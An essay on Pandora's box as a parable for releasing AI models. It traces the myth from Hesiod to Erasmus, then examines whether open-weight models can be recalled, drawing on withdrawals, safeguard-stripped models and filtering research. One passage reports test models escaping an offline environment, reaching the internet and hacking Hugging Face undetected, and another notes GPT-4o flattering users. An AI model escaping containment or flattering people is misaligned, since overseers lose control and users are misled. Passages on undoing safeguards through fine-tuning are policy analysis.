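# Pandora's Box as a Parable for the Irreversible Release of AI

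## What the ancient texts say, and what it means to release an AI model

To open Pandora's box is to start trouble that nobody can stop. The expression comes from a Greek myth about a woman who opens a container and lets out the evils people have suffered ever since. People who apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) usually mean that once someone has released a powerful AI system, nobody can take it back, so the time for caution is before the release.

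The meaning of "release" depends on who ends up with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model stays on its developer's or host's computers, and everyone else can use it only through a service that the developer or host controls. A company can close a service it has opened to the public, but once it publishes the weights, other people have copies. The comparison with Pandora therefore fits publishing the weights more obviously than opening a service.

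### The woman and the jar

The oldest surviving versions of the myth are in two poems by Hesiod, a Greek poet of about 700 BC. Only one of them mentions a container. The other, *Theogony*, a poem on the origins of the gods, describes the making of a woman who has no name and opens nothing. Prometheus, a trickster who sides with human beings, has stolen fire for them, and Zeus, the king of the gods, wants to punish them. On his orders, the smith god Hephaestus shapes a maiden out of earth. Athena dresses her, and Hephaestus adds a gold crown covered with animals so well made that they look alive. The historian Adrienne Mayor reads the woman as an artificial being. Zeus leads her out in front of gods and men, who marvel at her. The punishment is the existence of women, whom Hesiod compares to drones that eat what the bees bring in. He adds that a man who avoids marriage does no better, since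 he will have nobody to look after him when he is old.

Hesiod returns to the story in *Works and Days*, a poem of advice on farming and conduct addressed to his brother Perses, this time to explain why people have to work. He says that one day's labour would feed a man for a year if Zeus, angry at Prometheus, had not hidden the means of life. Zeus also hid fire. When Prometheus stole it back in a hollow fennel stalk, Zeus said that in return for fire he would give men an evil they would gladly embrace, and he laughed.

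This time more of the gods help make the woman. Hephaestus shapes her from earth and water, Athena is to teach her weaving, Aphrodite is to give her grace and "cruel longing", and Hermes puts in a voice and a deceitful nature. Hermes names her Pandora, "all-endowed", because everyone on Olympus has contributed a gift. He then takes her to Epimetheus, whose name means Afterthought. His brother Prometheus, whose name means Forethought, has told him never to accept a present from Zeus but to send it back. Epimetheus does not think of this warning when he accepts her, and he understands what he has taken in only afterward.

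Hesiod writes that men lived without hard toil or sickness until Pandora took the great lid off a jar and scattered what was in it. Only Elpis, usually translated "Hope", stayed inside under the rim, because the lid closed before it could get out, as Zeus intended. Countless miseries now wander over land and sea, and diseases come to people by day and by night, silent because Zeus took away their voices. Hesiod concludes that no one can escape the will of Zeus.

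Unlike in the modern story, nobody in Hesiod's passage forbids Pandora to open the jar, and Hesiod does not say that she is curious. The only warning is to Epimetheus, about accepting a gift from someone with a grudge. Hesiod also does not say where the jar came from. This is a puzzle because the word he uses is *pithos*, a large vessel for storing wine, oil or grain. *Can interpretations of the Pandora myth tell us something about ourselves?*, an essay on Oxford University Press' blog, puts the height of a pithos at five or six feet, so Pandora could hardly have carried it with her.

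Hugh Evelyn-White, whose English translation is still widely used, explained the jar in a footnote, saying that it held the gods' gifts to Pandora. In *Pandora and the Good Eris in Hesiod*, Zarecki (2007) argues nearly the opposite, that Prometheus must already have had a jar that size. He cites a variant in which Prometheus gets the jar from some satyrs and leaves it with Epimetheus, ordering him not to accept Pandora. If Zarecki is right, it is harder to argue that Zeus sent the evils with her. Hesiod's lines are compatible with either account.

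It is also unclear how much Pandora knows. Hesiod's verb for what she does to mankind is *emesato*, and translators disagree about how much intention it implies. MacLennan (1995) has her "devising" grievous cares for men, and cites the mythographer Timothy Gantz, who thought the word implied that she foresaw the consequences. Richard Caldwell's translation says she "wrought" them, which leaves open the possibility that she did so by accident. The essay from Oxford University Press allows for any motive from malice to curiosity to indifference, and suggests that the motive a modern reader finds probably reveals more about the reader than about Pandora.

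Everyone agrees that Zeus wanted the lid shut, but how it closed is uncertain. In Evelyn-White's translation the lid itself stops Hope, and in Caldwell's the woman shuts the lid. The translations differ partly because some editions of the Greek text print a verb meaning "threw on" and others print one meaning "caught".

### What stayed in the jar

Readers have been arguing about Elpis (Hope) since antiquity. The forum post *Works and Days 97* reproduces an ancient note on the line, which records an objection from Comanus, a king's chief cupbearer, who asked how Hope could have stayed in the jar when people have hope.

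Any answer to him depends on two decisions. The first is whether the jar is, in the commentator W. J. Verdenius's terms, a prison or a pantry. It is a prison for the evils, since they harm nobody until they get out. If it is still a prison when the lid goes back on, Elpis is locked away from people. But a pithos is also where a household stores supplies, and on that view Elpis is kept at hand for people.

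The second decision is how to translate *elpis*, which can mean hope, expectation in general, or the expectation of something bad. According to a count that the classicist Leinieks published in 1984, the good sense is about five times as common as the bad one in surviving Greek literature. That makes "hope" the natural first guess, though Leinieks preferred the bad sense in this passage.

M. L. West, whose 1978 commentary is the main English one on the poem, took *elpis* to mean hope. In his reading, the jar is first a prison for the evils and then a home for Hope, who remains with people as an "antidote to our present ills". This makes the jar's role inconsistent, since being inside it keeps the evils away from people but, a few lines later, keeps hope close to them. West knew this, but replied that the alternative would be absurd, because a poet can't show that evils are present by shutting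 them up, or that hope is present by letting it fly away. He thought the inconsistency arose because Hesiod was adapting an older story about a jar of good things and had not made all the parts fit.

Mark Griffith, in a 1983 commentary on the Greek tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, gave the opposite reading, in which Hope seems to be a blessing that Zeus withholds to make human life drearier. This suits a god who is taking revenge, and it lets the jar remain a prison throughout. It also fits the adjective "unbreakable", which Hesiod applies to Hope's home and Homer applies to fetters. But it leaves unexplained why a blessing was in the jar with the evils. Comanus's objection also applies again, because people do hope. Some four hundred lines later, Hesiod himself describes an idle man who "waits on empty hope" while he has nothing to live on, and calls this hope unwholesome.

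Those later lines have persuaded some readers that the hope in the jar is a delusion, and so an evil like everything else in there. The best-known version of this idea is in Friedrich Nietzsche's *Human, All Too Human*. Nietzsche wrote that Zeus left people hope so that they would go on living and suffering, which makes it "the most evil of evils". This explains why hope was in the jar, but not how it can do harm from inside when the other evils had to get out first. Nietzsche gets around this by adding to the story that people keep the jar in the house, believe it is a treasure, and reach into it whenever they like. The passage about the idle man also gives him less support than it seems to. Hesiod calls that man's hope *empty*, which he would hardly need to do if all hope were empty, and as a remedy he recommends building barns while it is still summer.

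The remaining possibility is that *elpis* here means the expectation of evil. This reading is at least as old as Aristarchus, the Alexandrian scholar of the second century BC, who answered the cupbearer's question by saying that the expectation of bad things stayed in the jar while the expectation of good things got out. On this view, closing the jar helps people because they don't have to spend their lives foreseeing the misfortunes that reach them. MacLennan notes that Gantz suggested something similar.

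*Works and Days 97* adds a good argument based on the silence of the diseases. On most readings, it is a stray detail that Zeus took away their voices. But if he shut people's warning of evils to come in the jar, then silencing the diseases is part of the same act. One objection is that *elpis*, the word for what stayed in the jar, normally means hope when used by itself. This reading also makes Zeus merciful, which is hard to reconcile with his laughter a few lines earlier. The nineteenth-century scholar Lebègue had to suppose that Zeus felt pity when he saw the evils leaving, but Hesiod mentions no pity.

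Some scholars don't choose between these readings. Fraser (2011) thinks Hesiod meant the passage to be ambiguous, according to the summary in *Why Does Hope Remain Inside Pandora's Jar?*, and Zarecki concludes that Elpis is "fundamentally neutral" because Hesiod gives her so little importance elsewhere. Friedrich Solmsen, a leading Hesiod scholar, admitted in 1949 that he still did not understand the idea. West's account is probably the best available, mainly because it explains both what the passage means and why it is confusing. Still, anyone who ends the story with the consolation that hope remained is relying on one disputed reading.

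### A jar of good things

A story of the kind West had in mind does survive. Babrius, who wrote verse fables in Greek under the Roman Empire, tells in his fable 58 how Zeus gathered everything good into a pithos, put a lid on it and left it beside a human being. Wanting to know what was inside, the person lifted the lid. The good things flew up to the gods, and only hope was still there when the lid went back on. In a prose version in *Aesop's Fables (Chambry edition)*, the person who opens the jar is *lichnos*, greedy or inquisitive. So the curiosity that modern readers expect of Pandora does have a Greek source, but in a story about an unnamed person and a different jar.

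The fable has none of Hesiod's difficulties, because the jar serves the same purpose throughout. It keeps blessings available to people, who lose the ones that escape and keep hope because it stays inside. Some evidence suggests that the idea is much older than Babrius. Theognis, a poet of the sixth century BC, writes that Hope is the only good god left among mankind and that the others have gone to Olympus. Zarecki reports that since the 1950s scholars have increasingly accepted the jar of goods as the original story, which Hesiod then altered. Verdenius disagreed because he thought that Babrius and other late authors had contaminated their sources with variants. If he was right, the fable is poor evidence for the version Hesiod knew.

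A few scholars have gone further and argued that Hesiod's own jar held good things. Girard proposed in 1909 that it held protective spirits, and that when they flew off, the evils already in the world were free to roam. Zarecki is sympathetic. He points to a later passage in the poem where Aidos and Nemesis, the powers of shame and retribution, abandon the earth for Olympus and leave only sorrows behind. The grammar also permits Girard's reading, since Hesiod writes only that Pandora "scattered", without an object, and the translators supply "these". His proposal is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the lines that follow. There Hesiod says that the *other* miseries, thousands of them, wander among men, and the simplest reading of "other" is that they had been in the jar with Elpis. Plutarch already understood it as a jar of evils around the start of the second century AD.

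Nobody in either story gets the contents back. In Hesiod's version something harmful escapes and stays among people, while in the fable something good escapes to where people cannot follow it.

### How the jar became a box

The box entered the myth about two thousand years after the jar. In 1508 the Dutch humanist Erasmus of Rotterdam retold the story in Latin in his *Adagia*, a large collection of proverbs with commentary, and replaced Hesiod's *pithos*, a jar, with a *pyxis*, a small box. He was illustrating the saying that trouble makes a fool wise. The fool is Epimetheus, and in Erasmus's version it is Epimetheus who opens the box.

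Erasmus also specified where the container came from. Thimann explains in *Boissards Pandora*, an article on a Renaissance treatment of the myth, that Erasmus has Pandora bring it down to earth as Prometheus's punishment for stealing fire. Thimann adds that scattered traces of the new word appear in Erasmus's writing before 1500, so its use in 1508 was not an isolated mistake.

West guessed that Erasmus had confused Pandora with Psyche, the heroine of a tale in Apuleius's Latin novel *The Golden Ass*. Psyche has to carry a box back from the underworld, and she looks inside despite a warning not to. This is only a guess, but an attractive one, because the tale has both the small box and the prohibition that are missing from Hesiod.

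People who could read Hesiod's original word also adopted the new one. Philipp Melanchthon, the German reformer, used *pyxis* in his Latin translation of Hesiod, where an Italian translator of the previous century had written *urna*. The French humanist Jean Jacques Boissard, the subject of Thimann's article, published an elegy in 1574 in which Pandora receives a metal box with the evils hidden inside. Epimetheus opens it, and the poem ends without mentioning Hope. In Boissard's drawing of the scene, Pandora wears the dress of a Venetian noblewoman, and tiny winged figures pour out of the box. Pandora's curiosity entered the tradition at about the same time. In a Spanish emblem book of 1589, Juan de Horozco blames the disaster on "female curiosity", and a 1743 French comedy on the theme is subtitled "curiosity punished".

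This changes what kind of act the opening is. A pithos stood in one place, often half buried in the floor, and a household took its food and drink from it. Lifting the lid was a chore, and Hesiod gives no sign that Pandora had to decide anything before she did it. A pyxis fits in the hand. It comes from somewhere else and releases no harm until a particular person chooses to open it, which is how people picture a developer deciding whether to release a model. Hesiod does describe a choice of that sort, but it comes earlier, when Epimetheus accepts a gift that his brother had told him to send back.

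## How the image has been applied to AI

### From nuclear power to autonomous weapons

People used Pandora's box to talk about nuclear technology before they applied it to AI. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, the art critic Jed Perl wrote in The New Republic's *Opening Pandora's Box* that the legend "has long been associated with the dangers of nuclear energy". Perl drew on Dora and Erwin Panofsky's 1956 study of Pandora in art, which describes a sixteenth-century drawing of the box being opened as "a terrific explosion" and "a blinding flash of light and power". Perl thought these words suited a nuclear blast better than the drawing, and pointed out that the book came out eleven years after Hiroshima. This doesn't prove that the Panofskys had the bomb in mind. Perl concluded from their book that the box "can be anything anybody wants it to be".

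A prominent early use of the image for AI also concerned weapons. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed an open letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, also called "killer robots" in the press release (Future of Life Institute, *Killer robots*, 2017). Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among them. The signatories warned that such weapons would allow wars to be fought on a larger scale than ever and too fast for people to follow, and that terrorists could use them or hackers could take them over. They then wrote, "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close."

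The signers were worried about countries developing a kind of weapon and did not mention companies releasing software. They also called the box "hard" to close, which is weaker than "impossible" and fits what they wanted. Toby Walsh, the AI professor who released the letter, supported a UN ban like the one on chemical weapons. Countries agreed to that ban only after armies had used the weapons, so his precedent is a technology that people partly brought under control after its release.

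### Pandora as the machine

Adrienne Mayor, the historian who reads Pandora as an artificial being, compared her with AI at length in 2018, in the World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI*. Mayor complains that someone "almost always" mentions the box in discussions of AI, and that it has become a cliché like the genie out of the bottle. She prefers the older story, in which Pandora herself is the technology. In her telling, Hephaestus builds to Zeus's specifications an android whose single mission is to get into a human household and unseal the jar. She charms Epimetheus, who lets her in.

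Mayor argues that people should listen to "Prometheans", who look ahead, rather than "Epimetheans", who are dazzled by quick gains. She counts Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among the Prometheans. Mark Zuckerberg, who had assured people that AI would bring great benefits, reminds her of Epimetheus and also of Elpis, or hope, because she thinks hope usually meant wishful thinking to the Greeks.

Much of this is in Hesiod, but Mayor added the mission. Hesiod never says why Pandora opened the jar or that anyone told her to. Her deceitful nature is some evidence for Mayor's view, though a deceitful person can still open a jar for an ordinary reason. Mayor's claim about hope is weaker. She writes that Elpis too "had been unleashed upon humans", but in Hesiod Elpis stays in the jar, and it is disputed whether she is a delusion at all.

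If Pandora is the AI system, the mistake becomes accepting her, as Epimetheus did, rather than opening the jar, and the warning is mainly for the governments, employers and users who adopt AI. The developers then correspond to Zeus and Hephaestus, who set out to hurt people, but most critics of AI companies don't accuse developers of intending harm. Prometheus is also an odd symbol of caution. He took a powerful technology from someone who was keeping it to himself and gave it to everyone, so supporters of open-weight models could cite him too.

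### A forbidden box and an escaping AI

The version that Mayor wanted to replace is still in use. *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* (Frampton, 2026), a column in the Winnipeg Free Press of 23 September, attributes the story to Hesiod but has Zeus hand Pandora a box and tell her never to open it. She opens it out of curiosity. The command and the curiosity, both later additions, turn the disaster into a case of disobedience. This fits AI awkwardly because the urgent warnings in the column come from AI's creators, and the companies that give such warnings are often the ones that ignore them, whereas in this version of the myth Zeus gives the warning and Pandora ignores it.

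The caption to the column's picture urges readers to heed those warnings before AI "fully escapes from its box". "Box" here has the meaning AI researchers have long given it, a closed-off computer system that is supposed to confine an AI and stop it from acting on the outside world. Unlike the evils in Pandora's jar, which get out because she lifts the lid, an AI might escape without anyone's help.

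Something like that had happened two months earlier. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that models OpenAI was testing internally broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI did not notice for several days. It had not decided to release these models, so more caution about releases would not have helped, though better containment might have. When a developer is about to publish a model's weights, more caution might help, but containment would not, because the developer has chosen to give the model away.

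### "Too late to close it"

The image seems to fit open-weight models well, but clear examples of anyone applying it to them are surprisingly scarce. *Open Source AI Models*, a page on a personal website last updated in January 2025, says that once a model is open-sourced, "you can't close Pandora's box". The page is not an authoritative source, but it is revealing because its author states the irreversibility as a fact while being only 55% confident that open-sourcing the most advanced models significantly increases existential risk, since openness also helps research and widens access.

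People who think the box is already open sometimes conclude that restraint is now pointless, though they tend to express this with other images or none. In *We gave AI the green light* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, Steve Schulwitz asks whether the cat is out of the bag and whether it is too late to put the genie back in the bottle. His gut feeling is that the time to rein in AI has passed, and he is thinking about preparing at home in case daily life breaks down.

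A more hopeful version appeared in The Hill after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people with its open-weight model. The article argues that much of the progress in AI comes from mathematics and that companies may publish their models to disrupt rivals. It concludes that restricting access may be "a futile endeavor" and that governance should come first.

The obvious reply is that Pandora has one jar, while AI developers keep making new models. Nobody can recall a model that is already public, but that doesn't settle what happens to the next one, which will probably be more capable. Several proposals rely on this:

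- Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* makes the case that society could have many of the benefits of open-source AI without "further release of cutting-edge unsecured AI".
- Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.
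- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes closed models, told the public in July 2026 that he would not support a ban on open-weight models. According to Perrigo, he wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of capability before its release, whether open or closed.

I think this reply defeats the claim that everything is already out, but it is weaker against the claim that a competitor will soon publish an equally good model anyway. Perrigo cites a common estimate that open models were three to six months behind the closed OpenAI models that carried out the hack. If so, a single developer that holds back may delay publication by only a few months, and a longer delay would require rules that also bind its competitors.

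### Five claims in one image

Someone who calls the release of AI a Pandora's box may be making any of these claims:

1. Nobody can undo the release.
2. Nobody knows beforehand what will come out.
3. What comes out is harmful.
4. Whoever opens the box decides for everyone else.
5. Hope remains.

None of the five follows from the others, and people who write about AI accept them in different combinations.

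They make the first claim, that a release cannot be undone, most directly about model weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, called releasing them "an irreversible action" in comments to a US government agency. Two US senators had made a similar point in a letter about Meta's LLaMA model, writing that released models "will always be available to bad actors" (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). The 2017 letter on weapons claimed only that its box would be hard to close.

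MIRI also makes the second claim. Developers find it difficult to predict what a model will be able to do after others have worked on it, because new prompting methods, added software and fine-tuning (further training) can all bring out new abilities. Once the weights are public, many more people can experiment, so a model that looked harmless at release may turn out to be harmful. The founders who signed the weapons letter did not need this argument, because they already had a specific danger in mind.

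The first two claims are much stronger together. An unpleasant surprise does less damage if the developer can withdraw the model, and a developer that knows its model is harmless has little reason to mind that the release is permanent.

The third claim is the least fair to the other side. Hesiod's jar is usually read as full of evils, so calling a release a Pandora's box assumes in advance that it will do harm, but people disagree about the effects of open-weight models. Hugging Face said that it could detect the July 2026 intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help. Amodei, who said he was terrified of AI-assisted attacks, still thought that whether open models add to the risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

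Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, makes the fourth claim without mentioning Pandora. In *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, he calls it terrifying that "a single company can unilaterally make this decision for all of humanity". The claim fits the publication of weights well, because one company can release them by posting a download link. It fits autonomous weapons less well, because the fear there is an arms race with many participants.

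Later uses of the image mostly omit the fifth claim, about Hope. Perl notes that the Panofskys' book ends with pictures by Paul Klee and Max Beckmann in which the box no longer holds Hope and stands only for misery and destruction. People who apply the image to AI usually leave Hope out too. Mayor includes it, but she considers it part of the problem.

### What research on metaphor has found

Brigitte Nerlich studies the metaphors people use for science and technology. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a November 2025 post on the Making Science Public blog, she lists Pandora's box among the early metaphors for the risks of AI and says it stands for "unspecified dangers". She objects that a vague metaphor lets everyone project their own concerns onto it, while a specific one gives people a problem they can discuss and perhaps solve. For example, when critics call a chatbot a blurry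 JPEG, they mean that it loses information, and others can check whether it does.

Nerlich drew up her categories with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says that the boundaries between them are very fuzzy. The categories are an informed reading of the debate rather than a measurement of it. Still, the 2017 letter supports her. Its readers can tell which danger the signers meant only because the sentences around the image describe it.

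Pandora's box is not among the 55 analogies for AI in the most systematic list, which Matthijs Maas compiled in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023). The closest entry is probably "source of unanticipated risks". Maas did not claim that the list was complete. A plausible reason for the omission is that nearly all of the entries describe what AI is, what it does or how people relate to it, whereas opening a box is something a person does.

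Maas discusses two other comparisons when considering whether researchers should publish AI systems that others could misuse. One is with open science, where researchers share their findings whatever the risks. The other is with computer security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because defenders can fix it. Maas warns that the security comparison may fail for AI, since an AI system may exploit weaknesses in society, which are much harder to fix than flaws in software.

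Ordinary people don't seem to use the Pandora image much either. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. Participants gave their best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like". After removing unusable answers, including those that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They grouped these by meaning with software, then merged the groups by hand into twenty.

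The most common images were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, and a search engine, at 9%. None of the twenty is Pandora's box. The nearest is a group of genies, wizards and fortune-tellers, at 4%, but the people who chose a genie were mostly thinking of what it can do rather than how hard it is to get back into the bottle.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. More than 1,100 of the metaphors fitted none of the groups, and a few mentions of Pandora's box could be among them or inside a broader group. The question was also about how AI works, and one about releasing a powerful AI system might well have drawn more mentions of the box. Even so, the results suggest that Mayor's "almost always" is truer of commentators than of the public.

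The best-known experiment on whether such images change people's minds is about crime. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported in 2011 that people who read a description of crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read a description of it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style measures. Cheng and colleagues cite this research as showing that the virus metaphor made people prefer rehabilitation to punishment. Maas is more cautious, noting that most people who read the virus description still favoured law and order, though the majority was smaller. Even this smaller effect is in doubt, because Gerard Steen and colleagues did not find it in a 2014 follow-up.

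No experiment seems to have tested whether calling AI a Pandora's box affects what people think of it. The closest one tested the effect of describing AI as if it were human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read several pages of articles about AI. Some participants read a version with human-like wording, such as a statement that nobody understands how the models "think", and others read the same material without such wording. The questions included whether people might lose control of AI and whether its effect on society is good or bad. The wording made little or no difference to the answers.

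A further group of 97 read articles that openly warned of catastrophe, and their views did shift substantially. A single reading can therefore change people's opinions of AI, but it is unclear what in the articles changed them. The articles contained both arguments about the dangers and an alarming comparison with nuclear weapons, and Hou and colleagues did not test the two separately.

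## Whether a released model can be taken back

People use the image of Pandora's box to claim, among other things, that nobody can undo a release. This is the easiest of those claims to check, because several developers have tried. Undoing a release could mean that a developer or host recalls every copy, makes the model harder to get, repairs the faults in copies people already have, or reverses the effects. Some of these are more feasible than others.

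### What the developer loses

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block users who break the rules, correct a fault for everyone at once, and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. It could stop offering the model, but people with copies could still run them and pass them on.

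The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Companies often use separate programs to check a model's requests and answers. They can publish these programs along with the weights, but anyone running the model on their own computer can switch them off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make this expensive.

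A licence can still forbid certain uses after download, but it is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

### Recalling the copies

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" of a released model. The developer doesn't know who has the files and can't delete them from other people's disks.

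In 2023 a Meta language model spread beyond the company's control, even though Meta had not offered it to the general public. In February Meta let researchers it had approved download the model, LLaMA. Within days the whole model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send files directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The two senators who wrote that such models would always be available to bad actors were complaining about this episode, in a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published that June. They doubted that "leak" was the right word, since Meta seemed to have vetted people so lightly that it should have expected the model to spread. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon closed because it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could close Alpaca because it was a service, but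 LLaMA stayed in circulation.

Acting faster does not seem to help much. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, another language model, and deleted it within hours. Their apology, reproduced by Android Authority, said they had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, meaning offensive or harmful output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. OctoAI, a commercial host, was also offering it to customers and published its own test as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft withdrew the model because it had missed a test, not because it had found a fault, so the surviving copies may be no worse than other models. The case is evidence that copies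 spread quickly, but it does not show that they did any harm.

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, a model that could generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. The project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), dates the release to 25 August. On 5 September Microsoft announced there that it had removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say what those uses were.

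By then a user had saved the code and weights and put them back online. The notes to this backup, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), record that Microsoft deleted the largest version from Hugging Face on 4 September. They also preserve Microsoft's first statement that the project would stay disabled until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not meet that condition for copies that other people held. Another person who reposted the model argues in *vibevoice-models* that Microsoft published it under the MIT licence, which allows copying, and that this licence still applies. If so, Microsoft may also have had no legal way to get the copies back.

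These cases can't show how often recalls fail, because journalists write about withdrawn models that turn up again, and a model that nobody had copied would disappear unreported. But a recall fails if even one person keeps a copy and shares it, and many people download a popular model.

### Making a model hard to find

Hosting sites can do more than developers to withdraw a released model. Bengio and colleagues think that when sites such as Hugging Face remove a model, they make it significantly harder for many casual users with bad intentions to get it, though determined people can still find a copy.

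The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator made by Runway, fits this view. In December 2023 Stanford researcher David Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion models contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Eight months later Runway took version 1.5 off Hugging Face. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But a group of AI safety experts had been asking hosting sites why they offered the model. They wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that they suspected their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them only that it had not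 taken the model down itself.

Version 1.5 was downloaded from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before its removal, though many of these may have been repeat downloads by the same people. After the removal, the model was still available on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people, and it later deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had some warning and organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, where they had names like "Test model". To find a particular one, a person had to know about a separate website that the archivists had built as an index. So roughly a tenth of the deleted models were available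 again on one large site, though an ordinary search would miss them. Other copies probably exist elsewhere. The ban clearly failed as a recall, but it made most of these models much harder to find.

Hosts don't always remove models consistently. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader advertised for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, including others from the same uploader, and Hugging Face did not explain why. Such models therefore remain available partly because hosts choose to keep them up, so their availability is weak evidence that removing them would be useless.

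### Counting models without safeguards

Several people have tried to count the public models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on making such models safer, Casper (2025) said a search of Hugging Face for two common labels returned about 7,000. Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already reported 11,598, from a search of more than 700,000 models.

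The totals depend on how people search, so the fall from 11,598 to 6,500 does not mean that the number of models is shrinking. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, is the most detailed count. It began with 17,727 candidates from Hugging Face, found mostly by keyword and then sorted by an AI model. About 30% were false positives. Of the remaining 12,360, only 3,471 were original altered models published between January 2024 and March 2026. Another 8,164 were copies that other people had compressed and repackaged to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were harmful datasets and mixtures of models. Keyword searches can also miss models, such as the renamed ones from Civitai.

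10a Labs argues that repackaging makes these models last, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites after a host deletes the original. This is plausible, but the company inferred it from how widely the copies had spread and did not track what happened to deleted models. Three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies, so a host could reduce the supply a good deal by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

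These counts don't measure how many people use the models. Downloads are a slightly better guide. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads from the site. It is therefore likely that most altered models have few users and that a handful account for most of the use.

### Repairing copies people already have

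The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. People who removed the safeguards on purpose are especially unlikely to want them back. A lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights before the first download.

Adding resistance to tampering at the end of training has not worked well. Casper estimates that the best methods of this kind withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or at most a couple of hundred, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests keeping a model from learning dangerous material at all, rather than teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

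The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the texts. For the others, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. For one version, a second program checked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The stricter filter, without this check, removed 8 to 9% of documents. The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but serve as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons.

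The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened the added safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models. Bengio and colleagues also report a tenfold advantage for filtering, but their figure appears to come from this experiment and so doesn't confirm it independently.

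A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question. Adding a second kind of safeguard after training helped prevent this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The researchers point out that a model may be of limited help to someone who can already find the right passage.

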